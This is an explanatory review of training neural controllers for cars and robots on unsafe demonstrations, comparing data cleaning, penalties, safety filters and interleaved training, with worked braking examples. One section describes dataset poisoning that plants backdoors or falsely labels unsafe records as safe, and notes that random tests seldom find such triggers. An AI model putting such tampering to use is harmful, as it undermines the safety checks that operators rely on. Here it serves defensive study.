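# Do Safety Constraints Guarantee Compliance in Neural Controllers Trained on Unsafe Data?

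## What compliance means for a neural controller

A neural controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. In a car, for example, it might use the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead to set the brake pressure. Engineers often train these networks on recorded data, which may include behaviour the controller is meant to avoid, such as a human driver speeding or a test robot bumping into a shelf. They can clean the data first, or keep it and add a constraint, which is a mechanism in training or in operation that holds the controller to a stated safety rule. Whether a constraint is enough depends on what counts as compliance, and researchers use words like "safe" for claims of very different strength.

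### The controller and its closed loop

Control engineers describe a system by its state, a list of numbers such as position and speed. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the system as a rule, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ). The next state depends on the present state x, the command u and a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. The controller, or policy, is a second rule, uₖ = π(xₖ), which sets the command from the present state. Together the two rules form a closed loop, because each command changes the state that the controller receives next. A small mistake by the network therefore alters its later inputs.

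A specification states precisely what the controller or the closed loop must always or never do. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes this as ordinary logic with added operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always keep clear of the wall" is a safety requirement, while "eventually reach the parking bay" requires progress, and a car that never moves satisfies only the first. A variant called signal temporal logic handles real-valued quantities and deadlines, and scores each run by the margin by which it met or missed the requirement.

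Behaviour cloning is one of the two usual ways to train a controller from recorded data. The data are pairs of a state xᵢ and the command ūᵢ that a demonstrator gave in that state. The demonstrator may be a person or a slower controller that needs more computation. Training adjusts the network π to make the average of ‖π(xᵢ) − ūᵢ‖² small. The formula does not include walls or speed limits, so a network that copies a reckless demonstrator exactly gets a perfect score. Even with good demonstrations, low imitation error does not guarantee success in the closed loop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, notes that small errors can take the system into situations missing from the demonstrations.

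The other way is offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, normally by trying out commands and observing what follows. The offline version learns only from a log of earlier states, commands and rewards. Its main difficulty, according to Schoellig and colleagues, is that the learned policy may reach combinations of state and command that the log hardly covers. Behaviour cloning copies a recorded crash like any other example, whereas offline reinforcement learning can use a crash with a low reward attached to learn what to avoid.

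### A car and a wall

Consider a car driving straight towards a wall. Its state is the gap d to the wall, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. The command is how hard to brake, up to 5 m/s². The only rule is that the car must not hit the wall.

Under full braking the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s. If the wall is only 8 metres away, no command can prevent a crash, although the car has touched nothing and broken no rule. With the brakes fully on, it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s. A monitor that checks only for contact would raise no alarm until then.

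*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) works through the same example for a robot and separates the states that satisfy the rule now from the smaller group that can keep satisfying it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall.

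A control invariant set captures this difference. It is a set of allowed states from each of which some allowed command keeps the system in the set. For the car, the states with d ≥ v²/10 form such a set, which means that the margin m = d − v²/10 is non-negative. If the car brakes at rate b, the gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate b, so the margin changes at rate v(b/5 − 1). Full braking (b = 5) makes that rate zero, and the margin stays constant until the car stops. Weaker braking makes the margin shrink. Full braking can therefore always keep a non-negative margin from shrinking, but no allowed command can make a negative margin non-negative while the car rolls forward.

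The car's largest control invariant set, which Derajić calls the maximal safe set, is therefore d ≥ v²/10. Smaller ones include d ≥ v²/5, which a driver can stay within without braking harder than 2.5 m/s², and, trivially, the set of states in which the car is parked.

Control invariance means only that some command would keep the system safe, and the network still has to choose it. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2025) also defines forward invariance, which applies when the controller is already fixed and means that every run that starts in the set stays there. A set is control invariant if some permitted controller would make it forward invariant. The car at d = 10 and v = 10 is inside its safe set, but a network that holds its speed there will drive it out of the set. This is why Hobbs and colleagues insist that safety is a property of the closed loop and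 can't be defined without a controller.

The safe set also depends on the model. If a wet road halves the available braking, the car needs 20 metres instead of 10 to stop from 10 m/s, and some previously safe states become unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. Few systems are as simple as this one. With two state variables, one can find the set by hand, but Derajić puts the practical limit of the standard grid-based computation at roughly five or six variables.

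### Four flaws in training data

"Unsafe data" can mean several things, and a remedy for one flaw may do nothing for another.

The most visible flaw is that the data contain unsafe states. A log might include the car at d = 8 and v = 10. Stopping in time from there would take v²/(2d) = 6.25 m/s² of braking, more than the car has, so no label for that state could be safe. Demonstrators do reach such states. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) simulates a driver who brakes with random strength when a pedestrian steps onto the road, and this demonstrator collided in 18% of runs.

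Unsafe commands can also appear as labels on states that are still safe. Take d = 10.5 and v = 10, and suppose the demonstrator holds speed for a tenth of a second. The gap falls to 9.5 metres and a crash becomes unavoidable. It happens just under a second later if the driver keeps holding speed, and about a second and a half later under full braking. Deleting only the moments of impact from the log would therefore leave in the command that caused the crash. Cao and Borrelli (2026) build their analysis on this case in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*. They assume that every recorded state lies in the largest control invariant set, but not that the recorded commands keep the system there.

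A third flaw is that the data can lack safety information, which is easy to overlook because the data may contain no violations. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes recorded expert driving as having many successful manoeuvres but few failures or recoveries, and little explicit comparison between a good trajectory and a nearby dangerous one. Crashes are rare even in very large datasets. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites a naturalistic driving study, SHRP2, that recorded only hundreds of crashes, compared with thousands of near-crashes.

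*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns ordinary driving logs into artificial emergencies, each paired with a response that avoids the collision. Training on them cut the collision rate of one driving planner, SparseDrive, from 52.7% to 28.2% in a separate closed-loop test, though the benefit varied between the two planners tested. This suggests that deleting every dangerous moment from a dataset is risky, because it deletes the recoveries as well. Some methods try to infer what is unsafe without seeing examples of it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) starts from safe demonstrations only, infers the rule that the expert seems to follow, and uses it to label new trajectories as safe or unsafe.

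Finally, someone may have tampered with the data on purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, 2025) applies the idea to demonstrations. A few simple edits to the dataset plant a backdoor, which a fixed trigger in the network's input later activates. Ordinary tests have some chance of revealing an accidental flaw, but they may miss a backdoor because they would have to include the trigger.

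### A ladder of claims

When researchers report that a controller complies with a rule, they may be making any of six claims.

| Claim | What it would mean for the car |
|---|---|
| Few violations in tests | The car hit the wall in 1 of 100 simulated approaches |
| A bound on average violation | Averaged over many approaches, the car spends at most 0.1 seconds per approach with too small a gap |
| A bound on the probability of violation | On an approach drawn at random, the chance of a crash is at most 1% |
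| Compliance on the training states | In every recorded state, the network's command keeps the gap at or above v²/10 |
| Compliance for every input | For every gap and speed in a stated range, the network's command obeys a stated rule |
| Compliance of the closed loop for every start in a set | From every start with a gap of 20 to 30 metres and a speed of at most 10 m/s, the car never hits the wall |

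The claims are only roughly ordered by strength. Those about averages and probabilities allow some failures but limit how many. The last three allow none within their scope, so their strength depends on how wide that scope is. For example, a controller that complies on every training state can still crash often in use.

Test results cover only the runs that someone tried. Falsification, a deliberate search for failures, is good at finding bugs, but Manganaris and colleagues point out that finding none does not guarantee correctness.

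A bound on average violation has the form E[Σ c(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ B, where c measures the violation at each step and B is the limit. The bound doesn't determine how violations are distributed across episodes. If c is 1 for each violating step and 0 otherwise, and B is 0.1, the controller may commit one violation in every tenth episode or a hundred violations in every thousandth. Because c sums to at least 1 in any episode with a violation, the probability that an episode contains one is at most 0.1.

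A probability of compliance has to be stated for a specific time span. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a requirement that the system stay in the safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. This is much stricter than applying the same bound to each step. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of violation, a 1,000-step run has about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

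Compliance on the training states covers only a finite set of points. Cao and Borrelli prove that, under idealised assumptions, their training method approaches compliance at those points. They add in a footnote that lasting safety would also require the system to start inside the control invariant set, the controller to give a safe command at every state the system actually visits, and the dynamics and constraints to be valid.

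Compliance for every input also covers the inputs between those points, but it is a property of the network alone, and its value depends on the rule. A network whose braking command always lies between 0 and 5 m/s² obeys the car's actuator limits for every input and can still let the car hit the wall. If the rule instead requires that the command keep the next state in a control invariant set whenever the current state is in that set, closed-loop compliance follows step by step, provided the dynamics model is right.

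The last claim is the one that matches what people usually expect of a safe machine. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, use it as their definition, under which a controller satisfies a specification if all trajectories from the given set of starting states satisfy it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, further distinguish safety certified up to a fixed number of steps from safety certified for all time, and they note that failing to certify a controller does not show that it is unsafe.

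*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) uses a coarser scale with three levels: a system encourages compliance, achieves it with a stated probability, or guarantees it. Not every application needs the strictest level. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard guarantees where a single violation would be catastrophic, as in a collision, and softer treatment for preferences or violations the system can recover from.

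### The means of enforcement

A penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the size of a violation. An expected-cost constraint limits the average violation per episode while training maximises the reward. Sun and Shoukry observe that building safety into training through reward design or constrained optimisation does not by itself make a controller provably safe.

Other methods act on the commands directly. A projection layer, such as the one in *ShardNet* (2026), is a final network layer that replaces a command with the nearest one in a permitted set. A safety filter makes the same kind of correction outside the network while the controller runs. Filters often rely on a barrier function, whose sign marks a safe region and whose rate of change is bounded so that the system cannot leave that region. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues,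 2026) describes attaching such a filter to a trained network as common practice.

Verification can establish which claim about compliance holds, for instance by computing the reachable set (all the states that the closed loop can enter), but it does not enforce compliance. If the check fails, repair changes the trained controller so that it meets the specification. Kresse and colleagues' method patches the controller's commands in selected regions of the state space and leaves its other commands unchanged.

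## Imitating unsafe demonstrations and imitating cleaned ones

An engineer can remove violations from the training data before adding any constraint. Behaviour cloning trains a controller to imitate its demonstrations, so cleaner demonstrations should lead to fewer violations. In experiments that directly compare cloning from unsafe and cleaned demonstrations, cleaning reduces violations but does not eliminate them, partly because a clone can break a rule that none of its demonstrators broke.

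### Averaging good and bad drivers

Suppose the car is 11 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 10 m/s. Full braking, at 5 m/s², would stop it in 10 metres. In this situation, 80% of the demonstrations brake at 5 m/s² and the other 20% at only 1 m/s².

Training with squared error finds the single command u that minimizes the average of (u − ū)² over these demonstrations. That average equals (u − μ)² plus the variance of the demonstrated commands, where μ is their mean. The variance doesn't depend on u, so the minimum is at u = μ, which here is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 m/s².

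At 4.2 m/s² the car needs 100/(2 × 4.2) ≈ 11.9 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s. Four in five demonstrators stopped with a metre to spare, and the fifth crashed at about 8.8 m/s. The clone crashes more gently than that, but it does so every time. The training curve doesn't reveal the problem, because the clone has the lowest training error possible for a controller that gives one command per state. The clone's margin, d − v²/10, starts at 1 metre and shrinks by 0.16 metres for every metre travelled. It reaches zero after 6.25 metres, and beyond that point even full braking can't prevent a crash.

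The clone tolerates more bad data when it starts with a larger margin. Starting from 11 metres, it crashes once weak braking makes up more than about 11% of the demonstrations, but from 12 metres it does not crash even at 20%.

Stopping the car within 11 metres takes steady braking of at least about 4.55 m/s². Removing the weak brakers from the data works here, because the mean command is then 5 m/s². Correcting their commands to at least 4.55 m/s² also works, because the average of commands between 4.55 and 5 m/s² stays in that range.

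### Averaging two safe swerves

A post in the road may be too close to brake for but leave room to pass on either side. If half the demonstrators steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right, all of them pass safely, so cleaning removes nothing. But the mean steering angle is zero, and the clone drives straight into the post. If 70% of demonstrators go left, the mean is 8 degrees left, which may still not be enough to miss the post.

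The two examples differ in whether the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its points. Safe braking commands form a single interval, which is convex. Safe steering angles form two intervals with a gap between them, and an average of angles from both intervals can fall into the gap.

Real demonstrations split in this way. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) shows robot demonstrations that start from similar states and then take different paths around the obstacles. Sometimes the commands form separate groups from the start, and sometimes they overlap at first even though the paths later separate. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on behavior cloning for self-driving cars, adds that a network trained with squared error may also collapse to one dominant choice instead of the mean, which would be the better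 outcome in the post example.

Many recent robot controllers avoid the averaging by generating commands at random. A diffusion policy, for instance, turns random noise step by step into a command, so it can go left on one run and right on the next. In *Diffusion-2BC*'s driving tests, a basic diffusion policy could express both choices but could behave inconsistently in complex city traffic when it had no route to follow. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, identify a more basic limit. A smooth map from noise to commands cannot jump from left to right, so some noise values must produce the commands in between. The map can make those values rare only by changing very steeply. A diffusion policy may therefore still drive at the post, though seldom, whereas a policy that averages always does.

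Switching between whole policies is safer than averaging their commands. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a mixture of two policies keeps its average cost within a limit if each policy does. One way to mix them is to toss a coin at the start of each episode and follow the chosen policy to the end.

The same work shows that inverse reinforcement learning, like training on squared error, can produce an unsafe controller from safe demonstrations. This method infers a reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise it. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems every reward it could infer from a safe expert also has unsafe optimal policies. Suppose that a cost limit allows a fast but risky route in half of all episodes, so the best compliant driver chooses the route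 by tossing a coin. A reward that explains the coin toss must be equal for both routes, so always taking the risky one is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

### Drifting into unfamiliar states

In the braking example, the clone also reaches a state that no demonstrator visited. When the gap has shrunk to 6 metres, the hard brakers are driving at 7.1 m/s, the weak ones at 9.5 m/s and the clone at 7.6 m/s. The data contain no command for the clone's state, so the network's output depends on how it happens to interpolate, and the clone may not keep braking at 4.2 m/s² as the calculation above assumed.

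Researchers call it distribution shift when the states a controller reaches in use follow a different distribution from the states in its training data. This can happen even with a single, perfectly consistent demonstrator, because each small copying error moves the car a little further from the data, where the next error is likely to be larger.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die out quickly. It proves that in these problems, every smooth, deterministic clone makes an error in use that exceeds its error on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grows by 10% per step, for example, is nearly 14,000 times larger after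 100 steps. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from expert data, including offline reinforcement learning.

In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but not the other, and the demonstrations contain too little information to show which system the learner is controlling. Sending no command would be stable in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any policy that imitates well enough destabilises one of the systems, and small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, plain cloning drifted badly and diffusion policies did better. Executing several predicted commands in a row helped further, but sending no command eventually beat every learned policy.

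This is a worst case, and the problem will be milder in many real systems. A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid it, and Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids it when the demonstrations are spread widely enough over different states. But if the system itself may be unstable, expert trajectories without that spread are not enough to avoid it, whatever the algorithm or type of network.

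Careful experts tend to produce data concentrated in a narrow range of situations. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, trained a small quadrotor to fly between obstacles by imitating an expert that knew where the obstacles were. With plain imitation, the quadrotor was safe in 41% of 100 simulated flights and in 3 of 12 real ones. In the real flights, it repeatedly backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backwards, even when the way ahead was clear. The expert had rarely flown backwards at speed, so the training data contained few examples of what to do next.

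Their remedy is to make the demonstrations more dangerous. At each step, an algorithm approximates the disturbance that would push the robot hardest towards a collision and adds it to the expert's command. The robot executes the disturbed command, but the dataset records the expert's original one, so the clone learns how the expert responds to dangerous situations. Trained on this data, the clone was safe in 73% of the simulated flights and 9 of the 12 real ones.

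The disturbance has to be directed toward danger. On a simulated four-legged robot, random noise did not improve safety, while the targeted disturbance reduced the collision rate to 19% at the largest strength Qiu and colleagues reported. They warn that stronger disturbances can push the robot into states it cannot recover from, where demonstrations are of little use for training.

Variety among successful demonstrations also matters. In *DiscoDemo*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated robot-arm demonstrations in simulation, discarded failures and runs with excessive contact, and trained the same network on 3,000 demonstrations from each of several sources. Demonstrations that solved a task in many different ways averaged 62% success in simulation, against 40% for the best alternative source. On the real robot, the figures were 78% and 39%. When Park and colleagues removed the generator's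 reward for diversity, the resulting clones finished quickly when they succeeded but had trouble recovering once they strayed from the one solution they had learned. These figures measure task success, so they are only indirect evidence about violations.

A safety mechanism can cause the shift too. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) considers robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into commands. If a run-time filter corrects a command in a way that never appears in the demonstrations, the robot enters unseen states, and the model's next commands become unreliable. The filter may still prevent a collision even though the robot fails its task.

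### Raw, cleaned and constrained training on a race track

Cao and Borrelli compared raw demonstrations, cleaned demonstrations and several training constraints on one task, racing a simulated car around an L-shaped track. The expert was a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. It drove fast but violated the safety limits in 31 of 120 episodes. An episode counted as a violation if the car strayed more than 0.55 metres sideways or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the track.

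A safety filter cleaned the demonstrated commands. For each command, it tries 57 candidates around it and returns the closest one it can certify. To certify a candidate, the filter predicts what would happen if a backup controller took over after that command, braking and steering to the centre line. The candidate passes if the car is predicted to stay on the track for 15 steps, with 2 centimetres to spare.

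The clones learned through DAgger rather than from a fixed log. In DAgger, the network gradually takes over the driving during training while the expert labels the states that the car visits. The network keeps training on a buffer of these labelled states, which here held up to 40,000 samples. This addresses distribution shift directly, because the expert shows what to do in the states that the network itself reaches, but it requires an expert that responds sensibly in those states. On a different simulated racing car, Qiu and colleagues found that DAgger did worse than plain cloning, because their scripted expert became erratic away from its usual path.

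Cao and Borrelli added constraints in two ways. The penalty versions use a weighted penalty that grows with the correction the filter would make. The interleaved versions follow each imitation step with one or more safety steps, which only pull the network's commands towards the filter's corrections. In the full interleaved version, the number of safety steps grows from one to eight during training, and the filter recomputes its corrections before each one.

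After 300 rounds of training, each network drove without a filter for up to 12 laps from each of 120 starting positions. Each version had three or six training runs with different random seeds, giving 360 or 720 episodes per version.

| Controller | Violating episodes | Share | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the filter at run time | none | 0% | 5.219 s |
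| Clone of the raw expert | 55 of 360 | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Clone of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 (best fixed weight) | 21 of 360 | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 149 of 720 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Penalty, weight 10, as many updates as full interleaving | 41 of 720 | 5.7% | 5.192 s |
| Penalty, weight 10, smaller training steps | 271 of 360 | 75.3% | 5.336 s |
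| Penalty, self-adjusting weight, ending near 4.4 | 56 of 360 | 15.6% | 5.201 s |
| Penalty, self-adjusting weight, ending near 19 | 46 of 360 | 12.8% | 5.178 s |
| Interleaved, one safety step | 84 of 720 | 11.7% | 5.142 s |
| Interleaved, seven safety steps | 9 of 360 | 2.5% | 5.150 s |
| Interleaved, growing number of steps, corrections not recomputed | 44 of 720 | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
| Interleaved, growing number of steps, corrections recomputed | 7 of 720 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

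Unlike the braking clone, the racing clone was safer than its expert. Averaging may have smoothed out some of the expert's most aggressive commands, but the comparison does not establish that.

Cleaning the demonstrations cut the clone's violations by more than half and slowed it by 0.045 seconds per lap. The filtered expert had no violations, so its clone's 24 must come from imperfect copying. Cao and Borrelli conclude that "safe labels alone do not give a safe policy". One reason is that a filter makes the smallest change to a command that it can certify, which tends to leave the corrected command at the edge of the safe set. Squared error penalizes a small miss on the unsafe side as much as an equally small miss on the safe side.

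*Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) reports a similar result from an older experiment. Twenty people flew a simulated lunar lander with and without an assistant that blocked or replaced dangerous commands. The assistant raised the share of safe demonstrations from 38.5% to 96%. In the hardest setting, a narrow passage between obstacles, a network cloned from the assisted demonstrations still failed to avoid the obstacles when it flew alone, but it could fly through safely with the assistant switched on.

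On the race track, results varied widely between the constraint methods. Most of the penalty versions did worse than simple cloning of the filtered expert, and the best fixed weight did only slightly better, since a finite penalty still allows some violation in exchange for closer imitation. Full interleaving had about a sixth of the violation rate of that best penalty, with nearly the same lap time. All seven of full interleaving's violating episodes came from two of its six training runs. Penalty results also varied between runs, and a single run with weight 10 accounted for 73 of that version's 149 violating episodes.

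Interleaving also has a weight, which sets the size of the safety steps, and it worked well only when that weight was large. It had 13 violating episodes out of 1,080 at weights of 10 and 100, but 137 out of 1,080 at weights of 1 and below. At 0.1, it did worse than the penalty with the same weight.

### Why interleaving made the racing clone safer

The safety steps appear to reduce violations mainly by changing the data in the buffer, not by directly pushing the final network's commands into the safe set. Cao and Borrelli tested this by taking the final buffer from a training run, discarding the network and training a new one on the buffer by plain cloning, with no safety steps. New networks trained on buffers from runs with seven interleaved safety steps had 13 violating episodes out of 360, close to the 9 out of 360 for the interleaved networks themselves. Those trained on buffers from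 plain cloning runs had 110 out of 360.

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the data. The safety steps are largest early in training, when they change how the network drives and so which states enter the buffer. The same expert that violated the safety constraints in a quarter of its own episodes then labels those states, and its commands there are safer to imitate.

Other measurements fit this explanation. The filter would have corrected the network on only 6% to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps. In each block of safety steps, 88% to 95% of the squared change in the network's commands fell on states that needed no correction. This violates an assumption behind the paper's proof that training approaches compliance on the training states, so the proof does not explain the result.

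The test has some gaps. The 110 violations are twice the 55 of the original clones, so retraining from scratch adds some variation. Cao and Borrelli also did not retrain on the buffers from the penalty runs, so it is unclear whether penalties improve the data less or something else limits their effect. The result still matters for anyone with a fixed log of past driving, because a constraint applied to a finished dataset cannot change which states the dataset contains. The interleaved network could improve its data because it helped to drive the car during training.

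### Keeping violations and labelling them

Unsafe examples can harm a cloned controller, but deleting them removes information it could learn from. A third option is to keep them and label them as unsafe. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) compared all three options on robot-arm tasks modelled on the board game Operation. The arm has to lift an object out of a container, and touching the container counts as a violation.

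Slack and colleagues started with PARROT, a method that learns a "prior" from demonstrations. The prior is a network that makes actions resembling the demonstrations more likely, and a reinforcement learning agent then uses it to learn new tasks faster. They normally trained PARROT only on safe actions from successful attempts. When they added unsafe actions from successful attempts, without marking them as unsafe, violations rose and success rates fell. Removing unsafe actions was therefore the better choice for a method that simply makes its training data more likely.

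The cleaned prior was still unsafe. On held-out data, it gave high likelihood to many unsafe actions. Its training had done nothing to lower the likelihood of those actions, and generative networks often assign high likelihood to inputs unlike their training data. On three of six test tasks, an agent with the cleaned prior averaged more violations over 50,000 learning steps than an agent that started from scratch.

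SAFER, the paper's own method, trains on actions labeled safe or unsafe, raising the likelihood of the safe ones and lowering that of the unsafe ones. It also uses recent camera images to infer a hidden variable that describes what is dangerous in the current scene. SAFER had the fewest violations on all six tasks, though on some of them its lead over PARROT was small compared with the variation between runs. On the first task it averaged 610 violations, against 6,332 for the cleaned PARROT prior and 2,045 for learning from scratch.

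A version with the same hidden variable but trained only on safe data averaged 5,929 on that task, so the variable alone does not explain the gain. SAFER also limits its agent to a range of actions in which at most 15% of the recorded ones were unsafe, and part of the gain may come from this limit. The method needs accurate labels and recorded failures, both of which can be hard to get for a car or an aircraft.

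### Tampered data

Safety labels help only if they are accurate. *Safe-RULE* (Jiang, Zhu and Kong, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker adds false records to the data for offline reinforcement learning. The attacked algorithms already had a safety constraint that limited the average cost, a measure of violations. The attacker's records showed bad behaviour but gave it zero cost and a high reward. With these labels, the behaviour counts as both safe and desirable. Removing the records labelled unsafe would not help, because the false records are labelled safe. Recomputing the cost from the recorded states could reveal the false labels, at least for a rule as simple as keeping clear of a wall.

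The false records made up 5% or 15% of the data. Across four algorithms and four simulated tasks, the attacked controllers had high costs in many settings. With 5% false records, one algorithm's controller had a cost of 208 on a task in which a simple robot drives to a goal. After the repair described below, its cost was 8.9. A larger share of false records did not always raise the cost. For another algorithm, going from 5% to 15% raised the cost from 31.1 to 69.0 on the goal task but lowered it from 35.7 to 14.5 on an object-pushing task.

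Ordinary driving tests would reveal a cost of 208, but they can miss other effects. On a simulated walking robot, several attacked controllers had a cost of zero and a reward near −3,000, whereas the repaired ones earned between about 900 and 2,000. A test that counts only violations would pass those attacked controllers even though they were useless.

A backdoor is harder to find. If its trigger appears by chance in one of every 10,000 test runs, then 1,000 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. If the trigger never occurs naturally, random testing will not find the backdoor.

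Once someone has identified the false records, the safest remedy is to delete them and train again from scratch. With one algorithm, this took Jiang and colleagues 132 to 276 minutes per task. Further training on the clean records alone is faster, but it does not guarantee that the behaviour learned from the false ones disappears. The group's method, Safe-RULE, makes the network unlearn the false records in 5 to 10 minutes. It lowers the network's estimate of the reward for the false records and raises its estimate of their cost above the limit, while ordinary training continues on the clean ones. This reduced cost or improved reward in many settings, but the repaired controllers did not always match ones trained only on clean data. The method also requires knowing which records are false.

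Unlearning, which removes what an agent has learned, can itself make a controller less safe. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) tested two unlearning methods on a simulated aircraft landing among obstacles, and the number of collisions tripled with both.

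## Penalties for violations in the training loss

Engineers who cannot clean their data, or who find that cleaning is not enough, often add a penalty to the training loss. The loss is then the imitation error plus a weight λ times the size of the violation. The same command can make both terms small if the demonstrations are safe, but if they are unsafe, the terms conflict and training produces a compromise between them.

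### The label and the limit

Suppose a warehouse robot must not exceed 1 m/s near a shelf, but in one recorded state the demonstrator drove at 1.2 m/s. With squared error and a squared penalty, the loss for a speed command u is

(u − 1.2)² + λ · max(0, u − 1)².

Between 1 and 1.2 m/s, a higher speed reduces the imitation error and increases the penalty. The total loss is lowest where the two slopes cancel, 2(u − 1.2) + 2λ(u − 1) = 0, which gives u = 1 + 0.2/(1 + λ), so the robot exceeds the limit by 0.2/(1 + λ). This excess shrinks as λ grows, but it never reaches zero because the squared penalty has zero slope at exactly 1 m/s, while the imitation error still falls as the speed rises. Driving slightly above the limit therefore always gives a lower total loss than driving at it.

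An absolute-value penalty, λ · max(0, u − 1), behaves differently because its slope is λ for any excess, however small. The minimum is at u = 1.2 − λ/2 for λ up to 0.4, and at the limit, u = 1, for any larger λ. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact because a finite weight eliminates the violation.

| Weight λ | Excess with squared penalty (m/s) | Excess with absolute-value penalty (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
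| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0 |

Correcting the label to 1 m/s removes the excess at every penalty weight, including zero, because both loss terms are then smallest at the limit. A penalty can still help with clean labels, since a network rarely fits its labels perfectly. With the squared penalty, an error of e on the unsafe side of the limit adds (1 + λ)e² to the loss, while the same error on the safe side adds e².

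Another remedy is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. With λ = 10, a squared penalty that starts at 0.98 m/s brings the command down to exactly 1 m/s. But the engineer has to know how far the labels exceed the limit to choose that margin. The absolute-value penalty has the same problem, because its weight must be twice the label's excess over the limit. A single label of 3 m/s would raise the required weight from 0.4 to 4.

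### Many states, one network

These calculations assume that training can set the command in each state separately. But a network computes its commands in all states from the same parameters, so changing the command in one state usually changes others.

In the extreme case, the network has a single parameter w and gives the same speed everywhere. The data contain the state near the shelf and one on the open floor, where there is no limit and the demonstrator drove at 2 m/s. The loss with an absolute-value penalty is now (w − 1.2)² + (w − 2)² + λ · max(0, w − 1). At λ = 0.4, which was enough before, the minimum is at w = 1.5, and the robot passes the shelf at 0.5 m/s over the limit. Compliance now requires a weight λ of at least 2.4, and the robot then crosses the open floor at 1 m/s as well. With a hundred open-floor states in the data, the required weight rises to 200.4. If a ramp elsewhere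 in the warehouse required at least 1.5 m/s, no weight would make the robot comply in both places.

Real networks have many more parameters and can treat different states differently, but their commands remain linked. Cao and Borrelli show that a small training step on the penalty changes the command in one state by a combination of the corrections needed in all the training states. A correction from another state has more effect if the commands in both states depend on the same parameters. A correction near the shelf can therefore disturb a command that was already safe.

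Commands in states outside the training data don't affect the penalty. If a network gives exactly 1 m/s at 2 and at 3 metres from the shelf, the penalty is zero, even if it gives 1.1 m/s at 2.5 metres.

### Why raising the weight is not enough

Cao and Borrelli prove that if the set of permitted commands is convex, the squared penalty generally leaves a violation, regardless of the number of states. They compare the result of training with the permitted commands that have the lowest imitation loss. If the limits exclude some of the demonstrated commands, the imitation loss still has a slope at that point but the squared penalty has none, so training can't converge there at any finite weight λ. Where it does converge, the distance from the permitted set equals the slope of the imitation loss divided by λ. Multiplying the weight by ten therefore cuts the violation roughly tenfold. The proof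 assumes that training can choose every command freely, so the shared parameters of a real network are an additional difficulty.

A large penalty weight also slows training. Training reduces the loss in small downhill steps, and a heavy penalty makes the slope outside the permitted set so steep that a normal step overshoots. In Cao and Borrelli's analysis of behaviour cloning, a step size below 2/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty weight, is enough to prevent overshooting. This limit is 1 for a weight of 1 but about 0.002 for a weight of 1,000, and the smaller steps also slow the network's progress in imitating the demonstrations. On the race track, shrinking the steps this way kept the network from learning to drive.

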